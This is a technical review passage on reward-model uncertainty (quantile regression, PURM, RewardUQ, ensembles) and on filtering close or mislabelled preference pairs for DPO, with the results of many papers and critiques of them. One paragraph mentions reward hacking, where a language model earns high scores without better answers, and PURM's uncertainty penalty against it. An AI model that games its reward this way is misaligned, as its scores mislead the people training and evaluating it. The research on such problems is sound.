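A reward model can predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. Dorka (2024) does this with quantile regression in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* and states that the method models aleatoric uncertainty. Training penalizes a model of the 90% quantile nine times as much for guessing too low as for guessing too high by the same amount, so its best guess is the value that 90% of the scores fall below. Dorka fits 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and truthfulness. A second network uses the prompt to set each attribute's weight.

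Estimating the quantiles requires absolute scores, such as helpfulness ratings, and only the second network trains on preference pairs. The spread also includes any variation in scores that the embedding can't predict. If short prompts get low scores and the embedding doesn't record length, the model predicts a wider range, and the missing information about length looks like disagreement among people.

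Dorka says the method can represent conflicting preferences as separate peaks in the distribution. But it combines attributes by averaging their quantiles, which can erase such a conflict. Suppose a response scores 1 for depth and 0 for accuracy, with no uncertainty in either score, and the two attributes have equal weight. Every quantile of the average is then 0.5, so the model predicts a score of 0.5 with no spread. The long Moon answer could therefore look uncontroversial even though its combination of depth and inaccuracy makes people disagree about it.

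The method scored 91.2 on RewardBench, a collection of pairs for testing reward models, compared with 90.8 for a similar model that predicts single scores. The benchmark tests only how well a model ranks responses, so this result doesn't show whether the predicted spreads match real disagreement. Dorka suggests that future work train on the conflicting votes themselves.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, learn a distribution from preference pairs alone. Their model, PURM, has two outputs for each response, a mean reward μ and a standard deviation s. It predicts

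P(A preferred to B) = average of σ(z), with z drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance s(A)² + s(B)²

Training adjusts both outputs to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so it pushes s down when the means agree with the label and up when they contradict it. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model becomes more confident where it is right and less confident where it is wrong.

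However, a preference probability is one number and can't determine both a mean and a variance. A mean difference of 1 with no variance predicts that A wins 73% of the time, and so does a mean difference of 1.6 with a standard deviation of 2. A thousand votes on the pair would establish the 73% but not which description was right. When the means are equal, the prediction is 50% whatever the variance, so labels on the boiling-point pair give no information about s once the model has learned that the responses are equally good. Anything the model learns about s has to come from comparisons with other responses or from how the network generalises.

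Sun and colleagues don't use s directly as their measure of uncertainty. They calculate how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of many other responses, and take the average. For two responses the overlap is

√(2 s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)))

PURM's uncertainty score equals 1 if the reward distributions it compares are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The PURM paper says this score captures both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, whereas *RewardUQ* classifies PURM among models of aleatoric uncertainty.

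The table shows how each kind of estimate should respond to a thousand evenly split votes on pairs like the Moon pair.

| Method | What it is meant to capture | Effect of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble or epistemic neural network | Epistemic uncertainty | Disagreement shrinks as all the predictions approach 50% |
| Bayesian last layer | Epistemic uncertainty | Uncertainty shrinks, and without the weights p(1 − p) it would shrink equally if the votes were unanimous |
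| Quantile regression | Aleatoric uncertainty | The votes change only how the attributes are weighted |
| PURM | Both | The means move together, which increases the overlap, but the votes don't determine the variances |

### PURM's tests of separation

Sun and colleagues simulated aleatoric uncertainty by reversing different shares of the training labels. They retrained the model for each share and averaged its uncertainty score over the whole dataset. The score rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the labels became more consistently reversed. Neither an ensemble of five ordinary reward models nor a single model with several heads showed this pattern.

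The test of epistemic uncertainty compared the chat questions in RewardBench with five datasets unlike the training data: two of mathematics problems, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. PURM's average uncertainty score was lower on the chat questions than on the unfamiliar datasets. The other two methods gave similar scores on all of them.

These tests show that the score responds to both ignorance and ambiguity, but not that it can distinguish them. Sun and colleagues used the same score for both, so a developer who saw a high score wouldn't know whether to buy more labels or drop the pair.

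The result with reversed labels may not depend on the learned variances. As the share of reversed labels approaches half, the best-fitting reward differences shrink towards zero, so the means move closer together and the distributions overlap more. With s fixed at 1 for every response, the overlap is 0.32 when the means differ by 3 and 0.97 when they differ by 0.5. An ordinary reward model would therefore tend to produce the same rise and fall if all its scores were given the same spread.

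The ensemble's flat line in this test also shouldn't count as a failure. Reversing labels at random adds noise without removing data, so a measure of epistemic uncertainty needn't change with the noise. The ensemble's similar scores on unfamiliar datasets are a real weakness. But PURM's higher scores there are hard to interpret, because responses of similar quality have closer mean rewards, so their reward distributions overlap more whether or not the subject is familiar.

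A better test would make one group of pairs noisy, leave a second group clean, and remove the labels from a third. A method that separates the two kinds of uncertainty should give high aleatoric scores to the noisy group and high epistemic scores to the unlabelled one. Averages over whole datasets can't show whether a method does this, or which individual pairs are worth labelling.

PURM did help with reward hacking, where a language model learns to earn high scores without giving better answers. Sun and colleagues subtracted the uncertainty score from the reward while training a 3-billion-parameter model. Its best win rate against GPT-4o was 54.7%, compared with 49.1% for a model trained with an ordinary reward model. Penalizing uncertain rewards can help against reward hacking whatever the cause of the uncertainty, but it isn't enough for choosing labels.

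### RewardUQ's comparison

*RewardUQ* compares four methods under the same conditions:

- an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen language model;
- an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of trainable changes to all the layers of a language model;
- a DPO-trained model that calculates its implicit rewards 20 times, switching off a different random part of its last embedding each time, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout;
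- a single Bayesian linear layer on a frozen language model.

Each method gives a response a reward and an interval around it. A prediction counts as true if the chosen response has the higher reward, and as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. Let T and F be the numbers of true and false predictions, and let CT and CF be the numbers of those that are confident. The ranking score is

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

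For example, if a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right and is confident on 40 of the correct ones and 4 of the wrong ones, its score is 40/84 − 4/36, or about 0.37. The score rises with confidence in correct predictions and falls with confidence in wrong ones, with some weight on overall accuracy.

Two further measures test calibration. One groups pairs by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each group with how often the response won. The other counts an error only when the observed rate falls outside the upper and lower bounds on those probabilities. A model could pass this second test by always giving bounds of 0 and 1, but intervals that wide allow no confident predictions, so its ranking score would be zero.

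The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training pairs, and repeated the training on datasets of 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. They tested all the resulting models on RewardBench. They started from Qwen 3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and from versions with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapter and dropout methods take more compute to run, so the researchers compared them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

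The Bayesian layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it fell behind the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered most. Both methods that rely on a frozen language model did much better when that model was already a reward model. With a general-purpose Qwen 3 model, they did worse than the adapter and dropout methods, which can change the language model itself. Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration was similar across methods, with an average error usually below 0.1. However, the error in the bounds rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model.

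This is useful guidance for building a reward model with error bars, but the measures don't test whether a method separates ignorance from ambiguity. Suppose a model gives two responses rewards of 1.0 and 1.1, each with an error of 0.1. These estimates are good evidence that the responses are nearly tied. If the model gives another two responses rewards of 1 and 2, each with an error of 3, the estimates give little indication of which is better. Both predictions count as unconfident because the intervals overlap in each case, but only the second pair is a good candidate for more labels.

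Good calibration doesn't show that a reward model can distinguish ignorance from ambiguity either. A model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated both when every pair is a tie and when it has missed the 95% pattern described above. The comparison also includes no experiments that use the estimates to choose labels or train a language model.

### When better uncertainty estimates fail to choose better labels

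Gleave and Irving tried that on real preferences, drawing from a pool of 92,858 human comparisons of automatic summaries of Reddit posts. Their reward model had 417 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the most promising one, until they had 4,096 labels.

None of the three acquisition rules tested did significantly better than random selection over five training runs. The first chose the pair whose predicted probability was closest to one half, and the second chose the pair on which the ensemble's predictions varied most. The third picked an ensemble member at random and chose the data point to which that member gave the highest reward.

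Gleave and Irving suspected that the first rule failed because label noise varied greatly between pairs and was often large enough to mask epistemic uncertainty. The ensemble was supposed to avoid this problem but did no better.

To find out whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault, they trained one model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They sampled new labels from those probabilities and trained an ensemble on some of them. Because they now knew the true probability of every label, they could compare the ensemble's variance on each pair with its actual error. The rank correlation was at most 0.36. It rose modestly with more ensemble members and with larger models, but giving each member a different sample of the data made no significant difference.

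The ensemble's correlation of 0.36 may be closer to the best achievable result than it looks. Even a perfect estimate of uncertainty can't predict individual errors, because a very uncertain model is sometimes right by luck. If the errors are normally distributed and the logarithm of their true variance has a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, the correlation between the logarithms of the true variance and the squared error is only about 0.41. We can't tell how close the ensemble came to its own limit without knowing the real spread of variances.

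Gleave and Irving's experiment remains the most relevant older evidence because it used human preferences between texts. Christiano and colleagues found that a similar rule helped on about three quarters of their robotics and Atari tasks, where the models didn't start from a shared pretrained network. That fits the explanation that shared pretraining makes ensemble members too alike. But Gleave and Irving tested only summaries, could choose from only 16 candidates at a time, and couldn't generate new pairs that might have been more informative.

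A more recent failure comes from *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*. Inoshita and Ueno (2026) classified Reddit comments into 28 emotions, using a dataset with three to five annotators per comment. They froze the language model RoBERTa and sampled 30 plausible versions of its final layer. They then chose training examples in 20 rounds of 500, either at random, by the entropy of the average prediction, or by BALD, which keeps only the epistemic part of that entropy. The table gives the final accuracy in three runs.

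| Selection rule | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALD | 29.7% | 8.4% | 20.1% |
| Entropy | 46.1% | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| Random | 45.6% | 45.3% | 45.4% |

BALD, which was supposed to avoid ambiguous examples, did far worse than entropy, which doesn't distinguish ambiguity from ignorance, and entropy barely beat random selection. Inoshita and Ueno attribute BALD's result to the rare emotions in the dataset. The model was trained on few examples of them, so its sampled versions make conflicting predictions about them, and BALD keeps choosing them until the training set is badly unbalanced. They leave for future work whether balancing the classes within each batch would fix this.

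If they are right, preference data should be less vulnerable in one respect. Swapping the order of two responses swaps the label, so neither label can be rare. But some kinds of prompts and responses are rare, such as those in unusual languages, and BALD could select too many of them in the same way. The experiment shows how an epistemic rule can fail, but not how often it would fail on preference pairs.

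More encouragingly, the model's aleatoric uncertainty in the same experiments tended to be higher for emotions that annotators disagreed about more. Across 23 of the emotions, the correlation was 0.49 on validation data and 0.34 on test data when the model trained on the full distribution of votes, compared with 0.29 on validation data for an ordinary ensemble. With so few emotions, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% interval for the 0.49 figure runs from 0.10 to 0.78. Training on majority labels gave a slightly higher correlation, so a model may be able to generalise across examples to learn roughly which subjects divide people, even if it never sees a split vote.

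Researchers could run a similar check on reward models with MultiPref, which has four votes per pair. They would train a model on one vote per pair, hold out the other three, and see whether the pairs it classifies as ambiguous are the ones where the held-out votes differ.

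## Experiments that remove close or difficult pairs

Reward models can't yet reliably distinguish ambiguous pairs from pairs they haven't learned to judge, so researchers who filter finished datasets use simpler measures, such as a pair's validation loss or the margin between its two scores. Several teams report that a model trained on the remaining pairs outperforms one trained on the whole dataset. But most of their filters remove both close pairs and pairs whose labels a model's scores clearly contradict, so it's hard to tell which kind made the trained model worse.

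*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used ten reward models to score the pairs in HH-RLHF, then ranked the pairs by how far the chosen response outscored the rejected one on average. Training on the lowest 20% of pairs harmed a reward model, and training on the next 20% left its accuracy near chance. Reversing the labels in the lowest groups helped, so many of those labels were probably wrong.

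### Dropping the most difficult half

The most direct case for removal comes from Gao and colleagues (ICML 2025). They used four supervised fine-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Mistral, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2) and two datasets, UltraFeedback and a smaller, cleaner set of about 7,000 pairs from the data company Argilla. They ranked the pairs in each dataset by validation loss, using six DPO models trained on random halves of the data.

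The experiments compared training on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to difficult, and on only the easiest pairs in random order (half of UltraFeedback, or 60% of the Argilla set). The models were tested on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. In these runs the judge was the reward model ArmoRM. Training on the difficult pairs lowered win rates on UltraFeedback by 9.4%. The easy pairs worked about as well in random order as they did sorted by difficulty, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the difficult pairs.

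The finished method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, from easy to difficult. The table compares it with ordinary DPO, this time using each benchmark's standard judge. The length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers. Arena-Hard contains demanding user requests, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Model and training pairs | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
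|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all pairs | 12.5% | 15.1% | 10.4% | 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B, easiest half | 28.9% | 27.1% | 17.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, all pairs | 15.5% | 18.2% | 15.9% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, easiest half | 25.3% | 24.9% | 24.1% | 48.8% |

The advertised gain of 9 to 16% is the rise in the raw win rate, in percentage points. Correcting for length lowers the gain to 6.7 points for Llama and 12.0 for Mistral, because Selective DPO tends to produce longer answers. These figures probably still overstate the gain slightly, because Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cut-off after seeing results on the same 805 prompts and took the scores for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper. WPO, a variant of DPO that reweights pairs, achieved much of the same improvement when trained on the full dataset, with length-controlled win rates of 24.4% for Mistral and 23.1% for Llama.

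The filter halved Mistral's score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, partly because mathematics problems are often among the difficult pairs and partly because the model stopped giving its answers in the required format. Keeping the easiest 60% of pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Qwen and Gemma lost only about 2 points and 1 point, respectively. So a cut-off that suits a chat benchmark can remove too many pairs for another task, and the safe level depends on the model.

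### Were the difficult labels wrong?

Gao and colleagues argue that most difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity rather than being mislabelled. Part of their evidence is that models learn pairs in a consistent order. They trained 40 models on different samples of UltraFeedback and recorded, for each of 300 held-out pairs, the training step after which the implicit margin stayed above 0.4. The order was very similar across runs, so a pair's difficulty isn't specific to one run. But a mislabelled pair has the same wrong label in every run, so models would also learn it late each time.

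They tested for labelling errors more directly by reversing the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs and training again. Performance dropped at the difficult end just as before, and they concluded that label noise was not the main cause of the drop.

That conclusion is too broad, because reversing the labels reduces the number of wrong ones only if more than half were wrong to begin with. If the labels on the most difficult pairs are random, they are still random after being reversed. If 30% of them favour the worse response, reversing them all makes 70% wrong. The test therefore excludes systematic mislabelling but not random noise. Gao and colleagues ran the test on the Argilla pairs, the cleaner of their two datasets. Difficult pairs did more damage on the other, UltraFeedback, where earlier work had found mislabelled examples.

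On UltraFeedback they tried a more selective correction, reversing only the labels that ArmoRM identified as wrong. The length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama. This is better evidence that obvious errors were not the main problem, at least if ArmoRM can spot them. It can't establish whether errors are the main problem in close pairs, because nobody can reliably tell which of those labels are reversed.

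An experiment with Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes gives stronger support for the role of model capacity. Gao and colleagues sorted the Argilla pairs from easy to difficult, measured performance at different shares of the data, and fitted a parabola to the scores. The best share was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter model also did slightly worse with a difficulty ranking from 3-billion-parameter models than with its own. If difficult pairs were simply noise, we might expect every model to do best with the same pairs removed.

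Wrong labels alone could also explain why the best cut-off rises with model size. Larger models tend to predict preferences better, so they should rank fewer correctly labelled pairs as difficult.

### Close pairs compared with contradicted labels

Deng and colleagues separated close pairs from pairs whose labels conflict with a model's scores in an experiment. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on separate subsets of 2,000 pairs from three datasets. Explicit margins came from Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and implicit margins came from a small model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. Both margins are signed here, so a negative margin means that the rejected response scored higher. GPT-4 judged the trained models, and the table gives their win rates.

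| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest explicit margins | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Explicit margins near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative explicit margins | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
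| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Training on pairs with margins near zero gave worse results than training on random pairs in all six comparisons, by 3 to 10 points. The smallest gaps could be chance, since the summaries and HH-RLHF each had only 400 test prompts. Training on pairs with the most negative margins gave results 14.5 to 57 points worse than random pairs. Ranking by validation loss puts contradicted labels at the difficult end, followed by close pairs, so the half that Gao and colleagues dropped probably contained many of both. These results suggest the contradicted labels did most of the harm.

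These results also count against the idea that contradicted pairs exceed a model's capacity. The training loss fell as quickly on the pairs with the most negative margins as on those with the most positive, and stayed high only on the pairs near zero. The small model easily learned the contradicted labels, and learning them made it much worse. Pairs near zero fit the capacity explanation better, although random labels would also be expected to keep the loss high.

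On two of the three datasets, training on 2,000 random pairs worked better than training on the full dataset. Part of a small subset's advantage may therefore come from shorter training rather than better pairs, so the random subset is a fairer baseline than the full dataset. A large margin also doesn't guarantee that a pair is useful. On the Reddit summaries, pairs with large implicit margins did worse than pairs with implicit margins near zero, and on HH-RLHF, pairs with the largest explicit margins did slightly worse than randomly selected pairs.

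### Keeping a tenth of the data

Deng and colleagues respond by combining the two margins in a method called BeeS, which follows from their argument that large margins offset parameter shrinkage. They cap each margin at an upper and a lower limit, rescale it to a number between 0 and 1, and treat the result as the probability that the label is right. If the two probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the combined probability is

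p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

BeeS keeps the pairs with the highest combined probability. Two values of 0.9 give 0.988, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5, so a pair ranks low if either margin clearly contradicts the label. The method is meant to keep only pairs with a large margin from every source, but the formula is a little less strict. A value of 0.5 doesn't change the result, so a pair with values of 0.99 and 0.5 gets 0.99 and ranks just above a pair with two values of 0.9.

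In the main test, BeeS and several simpler rules each selected 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the dataset. Deng and colleagues trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B on the original UltraFeedback and on a variant whose responses all came from the instruction-tuned Llama. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training pairs | Base, original responses | Instruct, original responses | Base, Llama responses | Instruct, Llama responses |
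|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 22.9% | 9.6% | 22.9% |
| Random 10% | 12.3% | 22.7% | 11.6% | 31.5% |
| Largest explicit margins, 10% | 16.6% | 26.3% | 21.1% | 35.1% |
| Largest implicit margins, 10% | 19.3% | 29.7% | 18.9% | 33.7% |
| BeeS, 10% | 19.5% | 30.0% | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| All pairs | 17.3% | 28.6% | 19.9% | 32.3% |

Training on the pairs BeeS selected beat training on the full dataset by 1.4 to 4.1 points. Random subsets of the same size did worse than the full dataset every time, so the gain here comes from which pairs remain, not just from shorter training. Selecting pairs by a single margin gives most of the gain, but the better margin depends on the dataset.

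The same researchers also tried selecting pairs whose two responses have nearly equal IFD scores, which measure how much the prompt helps a model predict the response. With the instruction-tuned model, this rule beat random selection by 5.5 points on the original responses and by 3.4 on the Llama responses, where it also beat training on the full dataset. With the base model, it did only slightly better than random selection on the original responses and slightly worse on the Llama responses. Similar IFD scores don't imply similar rewards, so these results aren't evidence for keeping pairs with close rewards, but they do show that similarity between responses is not always a reason to drop a pair.

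For other models, training on the 10% of pairs selected by BeeS instead of all pairs raised the length-controlled win rate from 18.0% to 26.0% for Mistral-7B and from 39.7% to 46.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but only from 50.0% to 50.2% for Qwen-2.5-14B. The smaller gain for the largest model fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that larger models can use more of the data, although a tenth of the pairs was still enough to match the full dataset.

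BeeS also helped when the model generated its own training data. In iterative DPO, the model answers a batch of prompts, a reward model picks the best and worst answers to each, and the model trains on those pairs before the next round. Deng and colleagues used 20,000 prompts per round and kept 5,000 of the resulting pairs. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate was 32.3% with selection and 29.0% without it for the base model, and 48.5% with selection and 44.5% without it for the instruction-tuned model. They report that many of the discarded pairs were ambiguous and came from poor prompts. They did not train on a random quarter of the pairs for comparison, so the effect of selection is less certain here than in the main test.

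BeeS removes close pairs, contradicted labels and moderately clear pairs together, so its success doesn't show whether a developer who has already removed the contradicted labels should also drop the close pairs. An experiment with an oracle reward model can separate these effects because every pair has a known real margin.

### Removing only the disputed labels

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower filter in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. They scored the responses in five open preference datasets with an independent reward model and dropped every pair whose rejected response scored higher than the chosen one. In four of the datasets, the reward model's scores matched only 70 to 80% of the labels. In the fifth, which contains only code, they matched more often, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easy to recognise.

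Removing the disputed labels helped on every dataset. The researchers trained a Llama-3.1-8B model with and without the filter and averaged its scores over 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following and code. The average rose from 51.4 to 52.9 on UltraFeedback and from 54.0 to 54.9 on TuluDPO, the best of the five datasets. The other gains were between 0.5 and 0.9 points. These improvements are modest, but the model scored 50.1 before preference training, so the filter roughly doubled the benefit of DPO on UltraFeedback. The benchmarks also don't depend on a judge that might share the reward model's preferences.

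This filter selects pairs by whether their labels agree with the reward model, not by how close the pairs are. For example, it keeps a pair with a margin of 0.01 and removes one with a margin of −0.01. Like any filter that depends on the label, it can make a slight preference look stronger than it is. The experiment supports removing labels that disagree with the reward model, but gives no reason to remove the close pairs that remain.

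Djuhera and colleagues went on to build a new dataset, UltraMix, from all five. They first kept pairs that met these conditions:

- a language model rated the prompt good or excellent, and harder than "very easy";
- the reward model agreed with the label;
- the chosen response scored above the 25th percentile for its dataset, or the 80th for the code dataset.

After the researchers removed duplicates, about 170,000 pairs remained, and Llama's average was 54.2, hardly better than with TuluDPO. They found that the strict filter had removed too many useful instruction-following examples. They put back about 17,000 pairs, mainly in mathematics and code, and another 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with prompts of only average quality. Llama's average rose to 56.0 with a dataset 30% smaller than TuluDPO. Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 62.1 with the new dataset and 59.6 with TuluDPO.

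Requiring agreement with the reward model helped only in combination with the other conditions. The recipe without this requirement gave averages of 52.9 for Llama and 58.8 for Qwen. When agreement was the only filter on the combined data, the averages were 51.7 and 57.8, also below TuluDPO. Llama's GSM8K score was 79.5% with TuluDPO, 75.0% with this single filter, and 82.5% with the full recipe. The mix of tasks in the remaining data can therefore matter as much as the correctness of the labels.

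### Choosing the gap when building new pairs

A developer who generates many responses to each prompt can choose how far apart in score the two responses in a pair should be. Developers usually take the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that with this method, going from 5 responses per prompt to 200 brought no steady improvement and often made the trained model worse.

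To find out why, they sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from each of four Llama and Mistral models, and scored them with ArmoRM. For each prompt they calculated the mean score μ and the standard deviation σ, then picked seven responses: the lowest, the highest, and those nearest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven responses make 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets for each model, one for each kind of pair, and trained a separate policy on each.

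The best results usually came from pairing a response near μ + 2σ with one near μ − 2σ. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than the usual practice. Keeping the same chosen response but rejecting one near μ + σ, which narrows the gap from four standard deviations to one, gave only 34.63%. Pairs of the highest and lowest responses did slightly worse than pairs near μ ± 2σ. They also had the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. This fits the earlier finding that "easy negatives" cause problems in DPO.

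The labels always follow ArmoRM's scores, so random annotator error can't explain the poor result for small gaps. The reward model may rank similar responses wrongly, or the pairs may contain too little contrast to learn from. The training loss hardly fell on pairs of the highest-scoring response and one scoring near μ + 2σ, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model being trained could not distinguish the two.

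None of the 21 kinds of pair, including those with the smallest gaps, made a model worse than it was before DPO. Every dataset had one pair per prompt, so using a close pair meant leaving out a clearer one. That is the right comparison for someone with 200 responses to choose from. But someone filtering a finished dataset usually has no clearer pair to substitute, and the experiment doesn't show that a close pair is worse than no pair.

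In practice, Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the best of all the responses and rejecting the worst of five random ones. They describe the worst of five as a substitute for a response two standard deviations below the mean (μ − 2σ), but if scores follow a normal distribution, it is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below. The method still improved, up to a point, as they sampled more responses, so exactly where the rejected response falls may matter less than avoiding the very worst.

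### A sweep of margins with little effect

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) found that the minimum rating gap required between two answers in a training pair made little difference. Their experiments, from 2024, used Direct Nash Optimization, an iterative relative of DPO. In each of three rounds, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o rates these answers and one of its own from 0 to 6. Pairs that meet the minimum gap become the training data for a DPO update.

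The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, varying the minimum gap from one to five. They measured length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o, which also acted as judge. The model's win rate before training was 31.7%.

| Minimum rating gap | Pairs selected | Average rating of chosen response | Average rating of rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
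| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The number of pairs fell by a factor of 82, while the win rate stayed within 2.4 points. Each setting had only one training run, and the raw win rates in the study have standard errors of up to 1.9 points, so the order of the five results means little. The results are a good argument for strict filtering if a developer wants to save computing, but they offer little support for the claim that close pairs do harm.

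It doesn't show that they are harmless either, because the amount of training changed along with the gap. At Tsai and colleagues' batch size of 32, one pass over 1,815 pairs takes about 57 updates, compared with thousands for the largest set. Clearer pairs might have helped while fewer updates hurt, leaving the score about the same. Training on equal numbers of pairs at each gap would separate the two effects.

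Even the loosest setting wasn't dominated by close pairs, since its average gap was 2.1 points. The sweep also had no unfiltered run. According to Tsai and colleagues, the Direct Nash Optimization paper did compare filtering with training on all pairs and found that filtering helped, but it used a different model, with GPT-4 Turbo as the annotator.

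## Experiments that keep close pairs or prefer them

Qi and colleagues train only on the most difficult pairs, the tenth of a dataset with the smallest implicit margins. Other researchers keep close pairs but change what the model learns from them. One team trains the model to imitate only the chosen response, and two teams label close pairs as ties.

### Training on the smallest implicit margins

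Qi and colleagues used four datasets. SHP has 385,000 human preferences, and Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow each have 61,000 to 100,000 automatically labeled pairs. They computed the margins with a Llama-3-8B model, then used the selected pairs to train a reward model built on Gemma-2-2B and a DPO policy built on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the reward models' total scores on RewardBench and the policies' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

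| Dataset | Reward model, smallest margins (10%) | Reward model, random 10% | Reward model, all pairs | DPO, smallest margins (10%) | DPO, random 10% | DPO, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

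The selected tenth beat the random tenth in all eight comparisons. The four DPO gains were small, between 0.9 and 1.3 points. A win rate near 18% on AlpacaEval 2 has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so each gain is weak evidence alone. Their agreement in favor of the selected tenth is stronger evidence. On Skywork, a random tenth also beat the full dataset by 1.5 points, so more than half of the selected tenth's lead over the full dataset came from training on less data.

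Reward models trained on the selected tenth had a higher total score than those trained on the full dataset only on SHP, by half a point. Qi and colleagues describe the total as an average, but it isn't the plain average of the four category scores they report. Plain averages would also put the selection ahead on UltraFeedback, by 1.5 points, and on RLHFlow, by 0.4. By either measure, the selection nearly matched or beat the full dataset everywhere except on Skywork.

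The loss on Skywork came from reasoning, where the selection scored 61% and the full dataset 84%. A random tenth scored 63%, so most of that loss reflects the amount of data rather than the choice of pairs. On RLHFlow, however, the selection scored 70% on reasoning and the random tenth 76%. The selection did best on Chat-Hard, the RewardBench category with trick questions and subtly different answers. It scored 78% there on Skywork, compared with 64% for the random tenth and 69% for the full dataset. Pairs that a preference-trained model gets wrong may resemble those in this category.

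### Are the selected pairs close?

Qi and colleagues rank pairs by signed margin, so the answer depends on how many of the selected pairs had negative margins, which they don't report. If their selecting model disagreed with labels as often as the reward model in the study by Djuhera and colleagues did, it would have disagreed with the label on every pair in the selected tenth, and we would learn little about close pairs from the experiment.

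An additional test on SHP varied the share of pairs selected:

| Share selected | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench total | 62.8 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 69.9 | 70.1 |

Training on the lowest 5% gave a far worse score than training on any larger selection. Adding the next 5% raised the score by almost 8 points, and adding more hardly changed it. We would expect this if many of the lowest-ranked pairs had wrong labels and the pairs just above them were better. But the low score could also come from training on half as much data as the lowest 10%, and Qi and colleagues didn't train on a random 5% for comparison.

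The method also worked for reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data, where the selected tenth scored 70.5, compared with 68.0 for a random tenth and 71.1 for the full dataset. This result is hard to reconcile with another on HH-RLHF, where Deng and colleagues found that DPO did far worse when trained on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins than on random pairs.

Response length doesn't explain most of the gain from selecting Skywork pairs by margin. The selected pairs had longer responses than average, but selecting the longest tenth gave a reward-model score of 73.0, only 1.1 points above random selection, while selecting by margin gained 4.0 points. Using two other models to select pairs gave scores of 74.9 and 75.0, so the gain doesn't depend on one model's mistakes.

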